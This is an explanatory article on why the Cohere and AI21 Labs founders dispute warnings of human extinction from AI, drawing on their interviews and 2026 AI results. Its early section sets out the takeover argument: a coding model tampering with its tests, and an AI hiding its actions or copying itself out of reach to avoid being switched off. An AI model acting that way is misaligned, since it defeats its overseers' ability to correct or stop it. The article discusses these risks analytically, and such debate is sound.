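# Why the leaders of Cohere and AI21 Labs reject warnings of human extinction from AI

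## The two companies, the four founders and the extinction debate

Cohere, of Toronto, and AI21 Labs, of Tel Aviv, became known for building large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, for businesses and governments. The heads of several larger AI companies have signed a warning that AI could cause human extinction, but Aidan Gomez and Nick Frosst of Cohere and Yoav Shoham of AI21 have publicly disputed such warnings. Commentators usually group a fourth founder, AI21's Amnon Shashua, with them, although he has spent most of his time on other companies for years. The debate first drew wide public attention in 2023, and new warnings revived it in September 2026.

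### The worry in three steps

In this debate, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The definition includes loss of control because people could survive a dominant AI and still have no further say in what happens to them. The existential-risk framing is the separate claim that extinction or loss of control is a leading reason to regulate AI or slow it down. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but remote, and who would rather have governments focus on fraud or faulty medical advice, rejects this framing without putting the risk at zero.

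Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, and people set the threshold in different places, so those who argue over whether AGI is near sometimes only disagree about what the term means. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans, either in every field or in one specified field.

AI now comes close to being superhuman in one field, mathematics. *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026), an interview with Shashua in the Israeli business daily Globes, reports that in the second half of November 2026, language models and the autonomous agents built on them (programs that carry out long tasks without supervision) proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. It also reports that Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic, proved Valiant's hypothesis,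 a 1979 conjecture about the limits of computation. Shashua told the newspaper that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude chose. But the extinction argument requires abilities well beyond mathematics, and superhuman mathematics does not by itself make a system superhuman at politics, persuasion or running a factory.

The argument begins with how capable AI systems could become. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its abilities down as rules. For more than a decade, more computing power and data have kept producing more capable systems, and nobody has shown that this must stop at the human level.

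The next step in the argument is that a capable system could end up pursuing something nobody intended, because training rewards behaviour that scores well and more than one aim can produce the same score. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model each time its program passes a set of tests. The model may learn to write correct programs, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. The developer sees the same score either way, and cannot yet reliably tell from the numbers inside the model which of the two it has learned.

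People who noticed that an AI system had a bad goal would want to retrain it or switch it off. But a system would achieve less of almost any goal after being switched off, so one that can plan has a reason to hide what it is doing or copy itself out of reach, even without malice or a fear of death. It could then cause human extinction as a side effect of pursuing its goal, much as people have wiped out species by clearing the land they lived on.

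The conclusion depends on all three steps, so it can be no more probable than the least likely one. A sceptic needs to reject only one step, by arguing that the systems will never become that capable, will never have persistent aims, or will always be possible to switch off. Those who worry reply that so large a loss justifies concern even without proof that it will happen, just as most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a one in a hundred chance of crashing.

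Even an AI that follows instructions could lead to catastrophe through misuse, which is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm. For example, someone might use a very capable model to help design a pathogen. The public debate often conflates misuse with the danger of AI that disobeys people, and the best-known statement on extinction does not distinguish between the two.

### The letter and the sentence of 2023

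In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most powerful model, a week earlier. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which in practice meant a halt to new frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time. It also called for independent audits before large training runs, more government regulation, official tracking of large pools of computing power, and public funding for safety research. The dangers it listed ranged from machine-made propaganda and the automation of jobs to loss of control over civilisation.

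More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when it came out, including Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, and Emad Mostaque, who then ran the image-generation company Stability AI (Kahn, 2023). The total later passed 30,000. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, also signed. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, criticized the letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates declined to sign, arguing that a pause by one group would not solve the problem. The laboratories did not pause their work after the letter was published.

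The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the second document, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. The statement says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no pause, law or agency. The Center explains on the same page that it kept the text short to open up discussion and publicize how many experts take the worst risks seriously.

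The one-sentence statement leaves out how extinction would come about, so one signatory could have had a runaway system in mind and another an engineered plague. It also gives no probability or date. The signatures are good evidence that many well-informed people thought the danger worth ranking beside nuclear war, but they do little to show that the signatories agreed on anything more specific.

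The heads of the companies building the strongest models did sign the one-sentence statement. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI, and Mostaque. Of these five, only Mostaque is among the pause letter's well-known signatories. Gates, who had declined to sign the letter, signed the statement. Endorsing a priority was easier for a chief executive than stopping work for six months. Some newspapers soon suspected the executives of courting publicity or favourable rules.

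None of the four founders of Cohere and AI21 is among the first fifty names on the Center for AI Safety's list or among the pause letter's prominent signatories, though signing took little effort and many of their competitors did. This doesn't prove that all four refused to sign, because hundreds of people signed the first document and tens of thousands signed the second.

### Gomez, Frosst and Cohere

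Gomez was an intern at Google in 2017 when he and seven colleagues wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. A transformer is a design for a neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connections are adjusted during training. For each word in a passage, the network calculates how much every other word matters to it and revises its representation of the word accordingly. The leading designs of the time processed a passage one word after another, but a transformer processes all the words of a training passage at once, so developers can spread the work over thousands of chips. Almost every large language model since then is based on this design, including those of the companies whose leaders signed the statement on extinction.

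Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, founded the company in 2019 with Frosst and Ivan Zhang. He helped develop the transformer, which is a good reason to listen when he explains what these models do. It is a weaker reason to trust his predictions about where they will lead, since others with at least as strong a claim to have built the field have reached the opposite conclusion.

One of those people is Frosst's former boss, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Before Cohere, Frosst was a researcher under Hinton at Google's AI laboratory in Toronto, and the two wrote papers together, including a 2017 proposal for a new type of image-recognition network. Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and his name is first on the Center for AI Safety's list. Frosst is still at Cohere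 and often speaks for it in public. He learned much of his trade from Hinton, who became the best-known scientist in the opposing camp, so ignorance of the technology is a poor explanation for the disagreement on either side.

Cohere sells enterprise AI, which companies and public bodies use for their internal work, rather than consumer chatbots. Its products include a family of language models called Command, tools for searching an organisation's documents, and North, a platform on which staff can set up AI agents. Much of its appeal comes from private deployment, in which the customer runs the model on its own or isolated machines and sends no data to Cohere. Cohere also appeals to governments that want what the industry calls sovereign AI, which a country or organisation can run and control without depending on a foreign supplier.

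### Shoham, Shashua and AI21

Shoham, Shashua and the entrepreneur Ori Goshen founded AI21, the older of the two companies, in 2017. Shoham is an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford University and a former principal scientist at Google. His academic reputation rests partly on research in game theory and multi-agent systems, which study how decision-makers with different goals interact. This research is closer to the subject of the extinction debate than most business software is.

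For years AI21's offer resembled Cohere's. In mid-2025 AI21 was still advertising privately deployed models, with reliability as a main selling point. But in May 2026 Globes' *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* reported that the company was dismissing 110 of its 180 staff and would no longer sell language models on their own, because they did not earn enough. It kept Maestro, a system for managing AI agents. A company that builds an agent has to decide which models and tools the agent should use, and there are too many combinations to try by hand. Maestro predicts the cost and chance of success of each combination, then runs simulations to find the best one.

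AI21 sold general language models to businesses when Shoham entered the extinction debate, but that description is now out of date, and the company's focus may soon change again. In the Hebrew interview *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה* (roughly, "We went through five stages of grief in an hour"), Assaf Gilead (2026) counts four changes of business focus at AI21 and mentions a new product that the chip maker Nvidia has welcomed. By November 2026, AI21 promised in *Our Mission* to let every company "own its specialized, frontier-level intelligence", which suggests models fitted to a single customer.

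In 2025 Shashua was chairman of AI21, and Shoham and Goshen were co-chief executives. AI21 now lists Goshen as sole chief executive and Shoham as chairman, and it no longer lists Shashua among the founders. Shoham still speaks as a founder with a stake in the company's success.

AI21 still appears to belong to its founders and outside investors. Globes lists Pitango, Intel Capital, Google and Nvidia among the investors but does not give the size of their stakes. The company has come close to a sale more than once. *AI21 Labs denies Nvidia acquisition talks* (Globes, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the chief executive denied that the company was negotiating with Nvidia, though Globes had no doubt that it was for sale. Talks with Nebius, a cloud-computing company, went further but collapsed in May, and the two companies signed a business agreement instead, as Ynetnews reported in *Amnon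 Shashua’s AI firm cuts over 60% of staff*. No buyer had emerged by early December. Google and Nvidia therefore own part of a company whose chairman disputes the extinction warnings. Google DeepMind's chief executive signed one of those warnings, so ownership alone does not predict a company's leaders' views on extinction.

Shashua is a professor of computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the founder of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology and says it has equipped more than 250 million vehicles. In July 2026 Mobileye (2026) announced that he would step down as chief executive as soon as the board found a successor. He would remain a director, and the board had offered him the chairmanship. Globes' *Mobileye slumps to new low* (2026) reported in late October that the company had still not named a successor, so he was apparently still chief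 executive as autumn ended.

His exit from AI21 came in the same month. Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years* reported that he had told the company he would leave both it and its board. The reports of his departure do not mention a sale of his shares, so he may still hold them. He now spends most of his time on doubleAI, a start-up he founded in 2023 with Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer. Its first commercial product is a model that rewrites software to run faster on graphics chips.

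Shashua's involvement in AI21 before he left affects how to read his statements about AI. Industry sources quoted in Globes' *Amnon Shashua doubles down on doubleAI* maintain that he never managed the company from day to day, and some of them hardly noticed his presence there. He told Tal Shahaf (2026), in the Hebrew article *אמנון שעשוע*, that he had stepped back from AI21 three or four years earlier and had only now made it formal. He had a motive to date his departure early because the company was shrinking, but the industry sources make his account easier to believe. It would put his withdrawal in 2022 or 2023, at about the time of the pause letter. Between then and the summer of 2026, he spoke about AI as AI21's chairman in title, while working mostly elsewhere.

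## What each founder has said about extinction

Gomez and Frosst have repeatedly rejected warnings of extinction, and Shoham has done so at least once. They differ in their reasons and in how confident they are. Shashua may never have taken a public position. Most of the founders' statements come from interviews and conference talks, where a journalist chose the question and sometimes paraphrased the answer, so a few of the strongest phrases in print are journalists' paraphrases.

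### Aidan Gomez

The Financial Times published an interview with Gomez on 15 June 2023, about two weeks after the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement. Mollman (2023) summarized the interview for Fortune in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use of our time’*. Gomez was responding to the earlier letter that called for a six-month pause, which he said was "not plausibly implementable". He added that spending all of our time debating whether a superintelligent AGI would drive people extinct was "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space".

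Gomez wanted people to worry instead about fake accounts flooding social media and about chatbots giving medical advice without a doctor's oversight. Mollman adds, in paraphrase, that Gomez considers an AI takeover exceptionally improbable. Gomez's own words in the article are mostly about priorities. He called the extinction stories "fantastical", which implies that he found them unlikely, but he gave no estimate or argument about their likelihood. He also objected to debating only extinction, which hardly anyone had proposed. The pause letter itself covered nearer dangers too.

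In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit, Gomez was more careful. He told the Guardian that existential risks should be "studied and pursued", although he still thought they could distract politicians from nearer dangers. On this view, scientists can work on existential risks while governments deal with the nearer ones. His support for research also suggests that he didn't put the risk at zero.

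The following month, Gomez criticized some of the people who worry about extinction. OpenAI's board had just dismissed Sam Altman, who was back in his job within days. Two of the directors who removed him had links to organisations close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Many of its members had come to see AI as a leading threat to humanity. *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez slams effective altruism in wake of OpenAI scandal* (Brownell, 2023) describes a letter Gomez sent to Cohere's staff on 22 November, in which he attacked the movement's "self righteousness" and argued that people who think they alone can save humanity become willing to take "extreme actions". OpenAI denied that any of its directors were effective altruists. Gomez was accusing people in the movement of believing in their cause too fervently, which is almost the opposite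 of exaggerating a danger for money.

Gomez gave his clearest denial on 18 June 2024 at Collision, a technology conference in Toronto. Deschamps reported the talk for the Canadian Press in *Cohere co-founder ‘skeptical’ of AI creating sci-fi doomsday scenarios*. Gomez described a story in which AI begins to improve itself, manipulates people, seizes power and displaces them. He called it "a sci-fi narrative" and expressed some empathy, but said "I just don't think it's true." He also expected AI to take a while to exceed human abilities "uniformly", meaning in everything at once.

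In 2023 Gomez mainly complained about how people were spending their attention, but at Collision he made a prediction. He still didn't explain which part of the extinction scenario would fail to happen. Slow progress towards superhuman AI would give people longer to prepare, but it wouldn't stop a superhuman system from having its own aims once it was built.

Gomez has since changed his mind about AI's effect on jobs. At Collision he did not foresee people losing them, but two years later, in Newcomer Pod's *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk* (2026), he said that AI might displace workers because it resembles people more closely than earlier machines did. He wanted plans for that outcome, such as retraining or guaranteed jobs. He also said that AGI had arrived "in many respects". Despite the episode's title, neither he nor the host mentioned extinction. The danger Gomez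 stressed was that democracies depend on a handful of large technology companies.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were meanwhile calling for regulation to slow AI development. Gomez replied on 13 September 2026 with *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay on Cohere's website in which he accuses the largest laboratories of trying to form a cartel. "I do not downplay the risks," he writes, adding that nobody has ever disputed the need for guardrails.

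He had indeed accepted the need for some regulation as early as 2023. His sentence about not downplaying the risks is only partly accurate. It is true of the dangers he describes at the start of the essay, including failures in banks and defence ministries, and cyberattacks that are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. But he had been playing down the danger of a takeover for three years.

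He discussed extinction again three days later at All In, an AI conference in Montreal. According to Be Giant's *How leaders of Canadian-made AI are working to dampen fears*, he dismissed figures such as a 10% chance of extinction as guesswork and said he was "more focused on the less sci-fi risks". He named cyber threats and the possibility that AI models could help people develop biological weapons. These are much graver than the fake accounts and bad medical advice he had talked about in 2023, and an engineered plague could lead to extinction. The "doomsday" scenarios Gomez rejects usually involve a machine that turns against people. He has said much less about whether people could cause an equally large catastrophe by misusing AI, though he evidently takes some forms of misuse seriously.

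### Nick Frosst

Frosst has made much of his case in a friendly argument with Hinton. Both men were in Toronto for Collision in June 2024, and Frosst gave an interview the day after Gomez's talk. "We don't think this technology presents a doomsday scenario," he said in BNN Bloomberg's *AI companies focusing on production over promises in 2024* (2024), stating Cohere's position as well as his own. He accepted that the technology carried "real-world risks" and put data privacy and security at the top of them. He also called Hinton a dear friend and said that years of debate had influenced both of them a little but had not brought their views much closer.

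Hinton and Frosst debated publicly at the University of Toronto on 25 June 2025. The university's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* reports that Hinton described two dangers, bad actors misusing AI and a superintelligent AI acting outside human control. Frosst agreed that AI safety matters but disputed how large the risks are and what form they take.

In their most quoted exchange, Hinton argued that large language models have subjective experience and come close to human consciousness, and Frosst answered that they are "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree". Whether a model is conscious has little bearing on extinction, because a system could pursue a harmful goal without feeling anything.

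Frosst and Hinton also disagreed about how much language models will be able to do. In a Canadian Press report of the event, published in Pique Newsmagazine as *AI systems may make mistakes now but are quickly getting smarter*, Frosst predicted that language models will automate 20% to 30% of the work people do at a computer. Hinton replied that the danger would come when the figure reached 80%. Frosst thought language models would remain unable to do much of what people do at work and at home. If he is right, the argument for extinction fails, at least for language models, because they will not become capable enough.

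Hinton warned that AI would invent new ways to find people's passwords, which Frosst called "unlikely", according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says AI companies resistant to “regulations with teeth”*. Some 15 months later, Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, wrote in his essay that the cost of attacking computer systems was falling faster than defences were improving. His claim puts him closer to Hinton than to Frosst on this point, though it doesn't show that AI will seize power.

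Around September 2025, Frosst began to criticize the motives and honesty of people who warn about AI. On 20VC, a podcast about technology investing, he called it "academically disingenuous" for Altman to promote AI's power while also raising fears about its threat to humanity. The Canadian technology news site BetaKit reported his remarks in *“Academically disingenuous”: Cohere co-founder calls out Sam Altman for AGI hype*. He went further in an interview for *Can AI Do Good?*, in the May 2026 issue of the Canadian magazine Maclean's, where he said that "people looking to raise lots of money" were behind much of the alarm.

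Frosst did not include Hinton in that accusation. In the same interview, he called their dispute an academic disagreement with someone he respects. He said that Hinton thinks language models will lead to AGI, and that he himself disagrees because he believes they have fundamental limitations. He also predicted that in ten years AI's arrival would look much like the personal computer's, which is compatible with a great deal of disruption but not with extinction or a permanent loss of control.

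In June 2026 Frosst spoke to trainees at an AI safety school run by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and sponsored in part by Cohere. Romanska (2026), in *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future*, wrote for CIFAR that he regards much talk of existential risk as unrealistic, including scenarios in which machines escape their servers or become self-aware. This is a paraphrase, and the word "much" leaves open whether he finds any of the scenarios realistic. He preferred to talk about energy use, inequality, misinformation and whether a model obeys the organisation that deploys it. He also warned the trainees about countries losing control of AI to foreign suppliers.

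### Yoav Shoham

In *Yoav Shoham*, an interview that Globes published on 30 March 2025, the interviewers asked Shoham about Hinton's warnings about AI. Shoham said that he respected Hinton but disagreed with him. He called whether machines can compete with human intelligence "a very open question" and said he thought nobody really knew the answer. He considered the question worth asking, but said that going from there to "death notices for the human race" was "a stretch".

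Shoham's position is milder than Gomez's or Frosst's. Gomez told his Collision audience that the takeover story wasn't true. Shoham said only that the people who believe it go beyond their evidence, which doesn't rule out a takeover.

The interviewers then asked Shoham for his guess. Over the next 20 years, he expected machines to give people new abilities and take over some of their tasks. Over something like 200 years, he expected brains to communicate with machines or bodies to absorb them, so that the question would become where the human ends and the machine begins. He explicitly preferred that question to whether machines will replace people. His answer is odd given that he had just said nobody knows how capable machines can become, since a gradual merger is one of several possible outcomes, but he did call it a guess.

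Shoham complained mainly that AI is "too dumb", because it can do amazing work and then produce complete nonsense. He said its ability to imitate people's voices and faces was the danger that kept him awake at night. He presented these as his own worries and did not argue that governments or the public should stop discussing extinction.

The interviewers also gave Shoham a chance to question the motives of people who warn about AI by asking him about Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and former student of Hinton's, founded the company with the stated aim of developing AI safely. Shoham pointed out that it was a business rather than a charity and said people should judge it by what it did. He did not suggest that Sutskever was exaggerating the danger.

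AI has become much more capable since Shoham gave this interview. Machines can now compete with people in mathematics, though whether they can do so in intelligence as a whole may still be an open question. He may have changed his mind, so the interview is best treated as his view in early 2025.

### Amnon Shashua

Short searches in English and Hebrew found no statement by Shashua about human extinction from AI. He has given interviews in both languages for many years, so he may well have made one. Until one turns up, there is no good reason to say that he rejects or shares the warnings.

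Shashua has named a more ordinary danger in the press, the loss of some jobs. *Amnon Shashua*, an article by Jaffe-Hoffman in the Jerusalem Post, quotes him contrasting the negative view that AI "will replace some jobs" with the positive view that it will make people's lives more interesting. The headline credits him with the view that AI could solve our most perplexing questions within ten years. He is an optimist, but many people who worry about extinction also expect AI to transform science.

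He came closer to the subject in a 2020 paper with Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shaked Shammah, *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*. It is about systems that follow the goal a designer gave them but cause a catastrophe the designer never wanted. They argued that some definitions of this problem are so broad that every technology would count as unsafe. They proved that most machine-learning methods then in use did not have the problem under their own narrower definition, but warned that careless use of the same technology could still lead to it.

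Shashua also co-wrote *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) with four others. The paper uses a simplified mathematical model to show that if training makes an unwanted behaviour rarer without removing it completely, some prompts can still bring it out. Neither paper forecasts extinction, and the one from 2020 is too old to be a good guide to his views on today's AI agents. But both show that Shashua has treated the control of AI as a serious technical problem, which makes it even riskier to assume that he agrees with Gomez and Frosst.

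### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Between them, Gomez, Frosst and Shoham have made four claims: that an AI takeover is improbable, that nobody can know how probable it is, that extinction is the wrong public priority, and that people who warn of it are acting in their own interest. Headline writers often reduce these to a single dismissal of "doomsday", and the founders sometimes move from one claim to another within a few sentences. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person can hold one without the others.

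To support the prediction that a takeover is improbable, a sceptic has to explain which step in the argument for extinction fails, and why. Frosst offers such a reason when he argues that language models have fundamental limits. Gomez mostly gave only his conclusion in his remarks at Collision.

The objection that the probability of extinction is unknowable applies to low estimates as well as high ones. If there is no evidence for an estimate of 10%, there may not be much evidence for one in a million either. A sceptic can reasonably say that the risk seems low but is impossible to measure. However, the more the sceptic stresses that the risk can't be measured, the harder it becomes to reassure anyone that it is low.

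Whether extinction should be a public priority depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be, whether governments can do anything useful about it now, and what they would neglect in the meantime. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might still agree with Gomez about priorities because they think no available law would reduce it, while someone who puts it at 0.1% might disagree with him because a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths.

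If the people who warn of extinction profit from alarm, their word deserves less weight, but the danger could still be real. The accusation of self-interest fits some of them much better than others. Altman runs a company that needs enormous investment, while Hinton gave up a job at Google. Deschamps reports that Hinton has helped to fund Cohere, so his warnings may work against his own investment.

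The table shows how strongly Gomez, Frosst and Shoham have expressed each claim. It leaves out Shashua because he has made no known statement on any of the four.

| Claim | Gomez | Frosst | Shoham | Change from 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takeover is improbable | Strongly, in June 2024 | Strongly, from 2024 to 2026 | Mildly: talk of humanity's death is "a stretch" | Gomez now spends more effort attacking other people's estimates |
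| Nobody can know its probability | Fairly strongly, in September 2026 | No clear statement | Strongly about machine intelligence, only by implication about extinction | New in Gomez's public remarks |
| Extinction is the wrong public priority | Strongly since 2023, though he wanted the risk studied | Moderately, by stressing other dangers | No clear statement; he describes his own worries | The dangers Gomez prefers to discuss have become much graver |
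| The people who warn are self-interested | Strongly, in September 2026 | Strongly since May 2026, with hints in 2025 | No | The largest change for both Cohere founders |

In 2023 Gomez portrayed effective altruists as zealots who might do something extreme out of conviction. By September 2026 he was accusing the largest laboratories of using fear to serve their own ends. Frosst publicly endorsed that accusation, according to BetaKit's *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez says Canada could become a data centre superpower* (2026). He had made a similar one about fundraising in the spring. Gomez has not strictly contradicted himself, because a movement can contain both zealots and opportunists. But the two accusations can't easily apply to the same person at the same time, so anyone who makes both has to say which people warning about AI each one applies to.

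It is harder to tell whether Gomez has become less sure that a takeover won't happen. His remark in Montreal was about other people's numbers, and he could object to a made-up percentage while still being certain that the true figure is tiny. Be Giant also paraphrases him as calling doomsday narratives misplaced. He most likely believes roughly what he did in 2024 and has found a new argument for it. He may have needed one because Hubinger and others were now putting figures on the danger, and calling the whole subject science fiction was no longer enough.

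The two Cohere founders disagree most about what AI can already do. In the spring of 2026 Frosst still said that language models would not lead to AGI, and weeks later Gomez said that in many respects it was already here. They may partly mean different things by the term. On 20VC, Frosst defined AGI as "treating a computer like a person", while Gomez seems to have meant a general system that can beat people at almost any problem they give it. Even so, they need different reasons for dismissing a takeover. Frosst can argue that the technology will never be capable enough. Gomez has largely given up that argument, so he needs to show that very capable systems will not develop harmful aims, or that people will be able to stop them if they do.

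## The claim that takeover is improbable and its probability a guess

Remarks by Cohere's founders and Shoham suggest an argument that an AI takeover is improbable, though none of them has set it out in full. They imply that today's methods will not soon produce a machine that outdoes people at everything, and that there can be no takeover without such a machine. So people who fear a takeover are worrying about the wrong thing. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows only for the near term, because such a machine could still be built later and take over then.

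### Scaling and "digital gods"

Frosst has done the most to defend the claim about today's methods. He criticizes scaling, which means improving a model by making it bigger and training it with more data and computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly, roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes ten times as much again.

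A sceptic can see diminishing returns in that curve, and an optimist can answer that it had not flattened anywhere in the range Kaplan's group tested. Neither can settle the matter from the curve, because it describes how well models predict words, and nobody has a formula for working out from a given error what a model will be able to do.

"As a scientist, I really don't think that's ever going to happen," Frosst said of AGI at a Toronto conference in October 2024, according to Balakrishnan (2024) in *Cohere’s Nick Frosst says it’s time to stop chasing artificial general intelligence*. He was less categorical in an interview excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst thinks everyone needs to be more realistic*, where he expected no "digital gods anywhere, anytime soon" and said that if the industry did reach human-level intelligence, it would take a long time.

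Frosst's evidence in 2025 was GPT-5, then OpenAI's new model. The host of the 20VC podcast thought it was worse than its predecessor, although OpenAI had used more computing power to train it. BetaKit reported that Frosst took this as a sign that more hardware may not give a better product. He also said that a shortage of data was holding models back. One disappointing release is weak evidence for a permanent limit, and much stronger models have followed it.

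Frosst may still be right that scaling alone would never have been enough. But developers now also train models by trial and error to work through a problem in steps before answering, and they let many copies work on a task together. Gomez told Newcomer Pod that these reasoning methods still run on the transformer and that researchers now do most of their innovating on top of it. The sceptical argument works only if every such addition falls short, and Frosst has given no reason to expect that.

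Gomez also said that nobody who worked on the transformer paper "had any idea what was coming", since they had designed the transformer for translation. If its inventors could not foresee what it would do within ten years, outsiders should be wary of anyone's forecast about AI, including a forecast of human extinction.

Some sceptics outside the two companies are even more confident. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). LeCun has argued for years that language models lack a proper understanding of the physical world, but he has also started a company, AMI Labs, to build machines that do understand it. So even if language models never become capable of a takeover, another kind of AI might.

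### Shoham on the brain

Shoham's doubts are about whether machines think like the human brain. In March 2025, interviewers from Globes asked him whether he agreed with Daniel Schreiber, the head of the insurer Lemonade, that silicon can do anything the human brain can. Shoham replied that nobody could say for certain whether a machine thinks as people do. He said that the more scientists study the brain, the more they realize how little they know about it, and that artificial neural networks work in a far simpler way.

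Even if all of this is true, a takeover may be no less likely, because a machine can outperform a person without thinking like one, as Claude's unusual proof of Valiant's hypothesis shows. And if nobody knows how the brain produces intelligence, we can't tell how much of the brain's complexity is necessary for it. Shoham concluded only that the question was open. His evidence supports that conclusion but gives no reason to think that today's methods will fail.

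### What the results of 2026 changed

By June 2026 Gomez had stopped arguing that AGI was far away, and he told Newcomer Pod that it had arrived "in many respects". But in the same interview he said that models were good enough for 90% of what businesses want, and that the remaining 10% would take a decade or more of technical work. He seems to mean a machine that beats people at a problem someone has prepared for it but can't yet do all the work of a company. That would fit his 2024 prediction that AI would take a while to surpass people "uniformly".

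The most striking evidence since then comes from mathematics. Globes' *As AI cos make math breakthroughs not everyone is cheering* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 studies with proofs of open problems in mathematics and computer science. One proved that Catalan's constant, which mathematicians have known for almost 200 years, is not a ratio of two whole numbers. Another proved that no computer program can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, had taken 10,000 agents and millions of dollars. Almost every new result took a single agent, usually with one prompt, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking on ChatGPT Pro.

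The mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin said in Japan Today's *AI challenges maths by solving the unsolvable*, "All the avenues of research I had are now gone." Shashua told Globes that only a few years ago an AI scientist would have found it hard to believe that a machine could become a mathematician of this kind. He called it an "AlphaGo Zero moment", after a program that mastered the board game Go in 2017 with moves that baffled experts.

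These results make it hard to believe that language models had nearly reached their limit in 2025, but they are weaker evidence about the abilities a takeover would require. Mathematicians and software such as Lean can check each step of a proof, so a developer can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward it only for correct answers. Nobody can run an election or a shipping port a million times to see which decisions worked. Frosst could accept all the proofs and still doubt that AI will soon be as good at work where success is slow to appear and hard to measure.

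Computer security is more relevant to takeover, and attackers there also find out quickly whether an attempt has worked. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two of OpenAI's newest models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since nobody was defending the network and the testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Still, eighteen months earlier Frosst had dismissed a much milder warning from Hinton, calling it "unlikely" that AI would find new ways to get people's passwords.

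### Shashua's superintelligence for science

Shashua has put his own time and reputation behind a forecast almost opposite to Frosst's. His start-up doubleAI, formerly AAI, aims to build superintelligence in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. According to Tharin Pillay's 2025 profile of him in TIME, Shashua thinks a shortage of geniuses holds humanity back in these fields, and that specialized AI could supply "great scientists at scale" within a few years.

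The company began as a small group of researchers who mostly published papers, according to Calcalist's *Shashua’s stealth AI startup raises hundreds of millions*. It has since raised more than $220 million and reached a valuation of $1 billion. In October 2026 it announced that it had solved a version of the longest path problem, which is to find the longest route through a network without visiting any point twice. The problem had been open for 38 years, and the solution cost less than $2,000.

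Shashua and his colleagues call their goal "Artificial Expert Intelligence". According to their paper's abstract, which Globes quoted, it should overcome the limits of both AGI and narrow AI by combining knowledge of one field with "critical, precise reasoning". The main obstacle is that small errors add up. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake. The researchers want a system to divide a hard problem into parts and check its reasoning on each, so that the overall chance of error stays below a chosen limit.

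This kind of checking makes answers more dependable, but a system could reason perfectly and still pursue an aim that nobody wanted. When TIME asked whether a superintelligence would share human values and goals, Shashua replied that mathematics rules out a guarantee. "It's a problem that will be managed," he said, rather than solved. He may have been thinking of his 2023 paper on the limits of alignment. The profile doesn't explain how he would manage the problem, but it reports that he thinks the work is worth doing anyway.

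An AI that was superhuman only at mathematics might be safer than one that was superhuman at everything, because it would know less about people and have fewer ways to act on the world. But the plan covers all of science, and an AI that was superhuman at biology could be very dangerous in the wrong hands. Shashua's position also removes a possible defence for sceptics who accept that very capable AI is coming, which is to hope that its makers will know how to give it the right aims. Shashua is trying to build such a system, and he thinks they can never be sure.

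### Hinton's reply to Frosst

Hinton answered Frosst's doubts at their debate in Toronto in June 2025, as Pique Newsmagazine reported. He complained that people treat every mistake an AI makes as proof that it never understood the question. Researchers had found that a model solves easy problems, takes longer to solve harder ones, and fails completely on still harder ones. Hinton pointed out that people do much the same, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. He expected developers to overcome the failures eventually.

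Frosst answered, "I think there's a limit." Hinton showed that mistakes are poor evidence of a permanent limit, but he didn't show that there is no limit. So far his forecast has held up better in mathematics and computer security. It is still unknown whether language models will do 80% of the work people do at a computer, the level at which Hinton sees danger.

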